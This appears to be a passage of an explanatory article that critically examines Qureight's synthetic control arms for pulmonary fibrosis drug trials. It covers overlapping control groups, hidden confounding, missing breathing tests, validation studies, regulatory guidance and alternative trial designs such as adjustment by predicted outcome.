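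The announcement describes the result as a significant "reduction in lung capacity (FVC)" compared with AP01. The wording is unclear, but it almost certainly means that FVC fell more in the control groups than in the treated patients, since the title of the conference poster reports a "treatment effect". Avalyn Pharma's *Avalyn Announces Multiple Presentations on AP01 and AP02 for Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) gives that title and lists the poster's authors, including Thillai and Walsh from Qureight and Avalyn's chief medical officer. Neither announcement gives the number of past patients or the size of the difference, so readers cannot judge from them how large the benefit might be.

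Qureight also called the analysis a "world-first in lung disease research" and said the synthetic arm replaced a human placebo group. But ATLAS had finished in 2021 without a placebo group, so the analysis did not spare anyone from taking a placebo. The 2023 comparison had already used outside controls for the same drug, though Qureight's use of scans to choose the controls may well be new.

### Why 1,000 control groups are not 1,000 confirmations

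All the control groups come from one pool, so they share patients. Suppose the pool has 200 people and each group has 40. Two random groups will share 8 people on average (40 × 40 / 200), and each person will appear in about 200 of the 1,000 groups. Keeping the best matches increases the overlap, because patients who resemble the treated group appear in more of the groups kept.

Drawing more groups gives a more stable average for the pool, but adds no information about patients outside it. It also does not reduce the random error from the small number of treated patients, which is usually the largest source.

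Suppose 40 treated patients lost 60 mL less FVC than the pool did, and that changes in FVC have a standard deviation of 250 mL. The averages of randomly drawn control groups would vary by about 35 mL, so the drug would look better than about 95% of them. That sounds convincing. But the standard error of the difference, counting each person once, is

250 × √(1/40 + 1/200) ≈ 43 mL

A difference of 60 mL is then only 1.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.17. Qureight may have avoided this mistake, but it did not explain in the announcement how it tested for significance.

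### What matching can miss

A more serious problem is that past patients can differ from trial patients in ways the records don't show. For example, some people with IPF might lose 100 mL of FVC a year and others 300 mL, even though they all had the same age, FVC and scar volume at the start. The slow decliners may have taken six years to build up that much scar and the fast decliners two, but a single scan wouldn't show the difference.

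Now suppose that the drug does nothing, and that three-quarters of the people who join the trial are slow decliners, compared with only half of the patients in the matched records. Perhaps fast decliners are too ill to travel to the hospital every month.

| Group | Slow decliners | Fast decliners | Average loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial patients on a useless drug | 75% | 25% | 150 mL |
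| Matched past patients | 50% | 50% | 200 mL |

The drug appears to prevent 50 mL of loss, a quarter of the decline. A larger study would make this false benefit more convincing. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about 11 mL, so the difference would look highly statistically significant. Matching on two earlier scans or breathing tests would help, because they show how fast each person was getting worse.

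#### The starting point

Half of the ATLAS patients on the higher dose had been diagnosed more than 27 months before they joined. If Qureight began follow-up of past patients at diagnosis, its control groups would include people who died or became very ill within those months and so could not have joined ATLAS. Including them would make AP01 look better than it is. To avoid this, Qureight has to begin follow-up at a similar point in the disease for both groups.

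The ATLAS patients also had to be unwilling or unable to take the existing pills, and some had probably tried them. They are therefore not quite the same population as past patients who were never treated.

#### Changes in care

Untreated patients are easiest to find in older records, such as those of the PROFILE study. Diagnosis and general care may have changed since then. ATLAS also ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, which temporarily closed most of its sites and probably changed how often patients caught other infections.

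The problem is bigger for new trials, where most patients already take an antifibrotic. Thillai told Foster, in *When placebos aren't an option*, that Qureight's next step was to build control arms from patients on standard treatment. Nerandomilast reached the American market only in late 2025, so few patients there could have a full year of records on it by the end of 2026.

#### Missing breathing tests

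People who die or become too ill to blow into a spirometer have no final FVC. If an analyst leaves them out of the control group, that group's decline looks too small and the drug looks worse than it is. Leaving them out of the treated group makes the drug look better than it is. In ATLAS, only 28 of the 45 patients on the higher dose had a result at week 48, partly because of the pandemic.

The way analysts handle missing values can make AP01 look modestly useful or remarkable against the same placebo patients. The loss of 34 mL on AP01 is 74 mL smaller than the raw average loss in the placebo group of ZEPHYRUS-1, the pamrevlumab trial, but 296 mL smaller than the figure from that trial's main analysis.

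### The same method with another drug

Qureight has also compared past patients with those in AIR, a trial of Vicore Pharma's drug buloxibutid. AIR had no placebo group either, and its patients had not taken antifibrotics. Clinical Trials Arena reports that FVC rose by 23.2 mL over 36 weeks in 48 treated patients and fell by 114.8 mL in the synthetic control arms, a difference of 138 mL.

The controls came from a database of over 10,000 people with IPF, according to Vicore Pharma's *Vicore Announces Presentations at the European Respiratory Society Congress 2025* (2025). Qureight generated 20,000 control groups and ended up with 408 of what Clinical Trials Arena calls "matched controls" in one sentence and synthetic control arms in the next. It is unclear whether these are 408 people or 408 overlapping groups, and the difference is important.

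Vicore had earlier reported that FVC in the same trial rose by 216 mL, more than nine times as much, but that figure covers only patients who completed 36 weeks, according to Quartr. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the synthetic control analysis included people who stopped early and that they had done much worse. If so, the gap reflects well on Qureight, because its analysis gave the more cautious figure.

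MedPath's *Vicore Pharma's Buloxibutid Shows Superior Anti-Fibrotic Activity for IPF Treatment* (2025) gives a p-value of 0.0025 for an earlier presentation of the comparison. If Qureight calculated it correctly, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the p-value does not account for hidden differences between the groups.

### Tests with a known answer

The best way to test a synthetic control arm is to compare it with a real one. If past patients can stand in for a placebo group, both groups should decline at the same rate.

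Researchers have tried this in IPF with the phase 2 trial of BMS-986020. They built one set of controls from the placebo groups of earlier trials and others from an American patient registry and hospital records. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that the controls from earlier trials closely matched the real placebo group and the others did not. The registry and hospital patients declined more slowly than the placebo group, so they would have made a drug look less effective than it was. The example above had the opposite error, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. The researchers did not use Qureight's scan measurements, which might have improved the match.

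Results in other diseases can be better. *Constructing an External Control Arm Using the French REALYSA Cohort* compared 410 patients from a lymphoma trial with 191 from routine care who had the same treatment. The hazard ratio for the disease getting worse or the patient dying was 0.98, close to the ideal of 1. But the confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 1.62, so the study could not rule out a fairly large bias.

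Weighting worked better than matching in that study. In a common version of weighting, a model estimates the probability e that a person with certain characteristics belongs to the trial rather than the records. Each past patient then counts e/(1 − e) times. A patient with a probability of 0.75 counts as three people, and one with a probability of 0.2 counts as a quarter of a person. Weighting can use the whole pool at once, so researchers don't need to draw thousands of groups.

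Qureight could run the same kind of test by taking the placebo group of a finished IPF trial, building a synthetic arm for it and checking that the difference between the two groups is close to zero. Doing this for several trials would be more persuasive than another analysis of a drug whose true effect is unknown.

### When past patients are useful

Finding enough patients for a placebo group is hard in a rare disease, and many dying patients would rather have the experimental drug. Lyn Baranowski, Avalyn's chief executive, told Foster that leaving trial patients untreated also raises ethical concerns.

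These are good arguments, but the ethical one is weaker in trials that add the new drug or a placebo to existing treatment, since patients in the placebo group can still take an antifibrotic. A company can also compare its drug with an approved one, as PureTech is doing in its phase 3 trial of deupirfenidone against pirfenidone, according to Respiratory Therapy. This design keeps random assignment without giving anyone a placebo alone, though it usually takes more patients because the difference between two working drugs is smaller.

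Past patients are probably most useful for deciding whether to continue developing a drug after a small early trial. *Application of Real-World Data to External Control Groups* suggests using them to set a threshold before the results arrive. For example, a company could decide to start a larger trial only if FVC falls by less than half as much as in similar past patients. If the comparison is wrong, the company may waste money or drop a good drug, but the larger trial should stop an ineffective drug from reaching patients.

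Thillai told Foster that synthetic arms are "not intended to fully replace enrolled control patients" and that their purpose is to reduce the number needed. AI World's *Cambridge's Qureight closes $20M Series B* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing smaller comparison groups "without compromising statistical rigour". That would be true only if the past patients were comparable to those in the trial, which a company can't know in advance.

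### The regulators' position

Regulators allow external controls but are cautious about them. International guidelines from 2000 reserve them for diseases with a highly predictable course and drugs with a dramatic effect. IPF fits these criteria poorly because patients decline at very different rates and current drugs only slow the decline.

In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA recommends that a company running one of these trials choose the external controls and plan the analysis before the trial begins. Qureight's analysis of AP01 came more than three years after ATLAS ended, so it is exploratory, like the company's scan analysis of the rentosertib trial.

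Cancer drugs have had more success with this approach. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives two examples of approvals supported by data from patients outside the trial: erdafitinib for a bladder cancer and blinatumomab for a leukaemia. The blinatumomab trial measured whether the last detectable cancer cells disappeared. Tumours rarely shrink and leukaemia cells rarely vanish without treatment, so even an imperfect comparison can be convincing. Such a comparison could much more easily produce a 100 mL difference in FVC by accident.

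Avalyn had not proposed a synthetic control arm to regulators when Baranowski spoke to Foster. She said the company would keep working with Qureight to build evidence for a possible discussion.

### Using past data without giving up randomisation

A company can use past patients and still randomly assign some people to placebo. The table compares four designs for a trial of one dose, assuming the 227 mL standard deviation used earlier for PROPEL-IPF. All four have a standard error of about 31 mL. The last column shows the error if past patients decline 50 mL faster than the trial's own placebo patients would.

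| Design | On the drug | On placebo | Past patients as controls | Error from past patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomised trial | 108 | 108 | 0 | None |
| Synthetic control arm only | 108 | 0 | 108 | 50 mL |
| Smaller placebo group plus past patients | 108 | 54 | 54 | 25 mL |
| Adjustment by predicted outcome | 81 | 81 | 0 | None |

#### A smaller placebo group

Adding past patients to a smaller placebo group halves the error here because the past patients make up only half of the controls. The researchers can also compare the two groups and give the past patients less weight if their results differ. But this check is weak when the groups are small. With 54 people in each, a real difference of 50 mL would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

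*External Control Augmentation Increases Estimates Precision for Finerenone plus Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors* used this approach with a kidney drug. The researchers searched 8,272 outside patients and matched 877 of them to trial patients on 43 variables, leaving almost no difference between the two groups' averages. IPF is too rare for most companies to have that many patients to choose from, and even patients who match perfectly on 43 variables can differ on one that wasn't matched.

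#### Adjustment by predicted outcome

In the other design, past patients train a model that predicts how much FVC each trial patient will lose. The model uses only information from before treatment, such as age, FVC and the first scan. The researchers then fit

change in FVC = a + b × drug + c × prediction + error

where "drug" is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for those on placebo, and b is the estimated effect of the drug. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real changes, the number of patients needed falls by a factor of 1 − r².

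The table assumes a correlation of 0.5, which cuts each group from 108 patients to 81. That correlation may be optimistic for FVC, since part of any measured change is measurement error that no model can predict. A correlation of 0.3 would cut each group by only about ten patients.

A bad model does little harm with this method. Random assignment balances the predictions between the two groups, so if the predictions are useless, c will be close to zero and the trial will work much like an ordinary one. The EMA accepted a method of this kind in 2022. The method would suit Qureight because the company could use its scans and past patients without asking anyone to trust that those patients match the trial's.

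### The trials that followed

Avalyn's next trial of AP01, called MIST, does have a placebo group. It randomly assigned 398 people with progressive pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring that keeps getting worse) to one of two doses or a placebo for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is FVC, and the main results are due in the second half of 2027, according to Avalyn Pharma's *Avalyn Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results and Recent Business Highlights* (2026). Up to 30% of patients can be taking nintedanib, according to Mayo Clinic's *A Study Evaluating The Safety And Efficacy Of Inhaled AP01*.

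AURA is better evidence than MIST of whether Avalyn trusts synthetic control arms. The American Lung Association dates MIST's start to March 2024, more than a year before Qureight's announcement, so that trial doesn't show that Avalyn distrusts them. Avalyn started AURA, a trial of inhaled nintedanib, after the synthetic control analysis, and it still plans to give some of the 160 IPF patients a nebulised placebo, according to OINDPnews' *Avalyn initiates Phase 2 trial of AP02 nintedanib inhalation solution* (2026).

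Vicore's ASPIRE trial of buloxibutid will be a better test of Qureight's method than MIST, because it involves the same disease as the earlier trial and one group takes the same dose. ASPIRE randomly assigned 378 patients to one of two doses or a placebo for 52 weeks. Vicore planned to check by the end of 2026 whether the trial was worth continuing, according to Quartr's *Vicore Pharma (VICO) Status update summary*. Vicore Pharma (2026) expects the main results in mid-2027.

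With about 126 patients per group, ASPIRE should be able to detect a benefit as large as the 138 mL in Qureight's analysis. A somewhat smaller benefit would not prove the method wrong, because patients in ASPIRE can take nintedanib or nerandomilast, which leaves less decline to prevent. The fairest comparison will be between ASPIRE patients who take neither drug and the synthetic control arm, especially if Vicore reports their FVC at 36 weeks.
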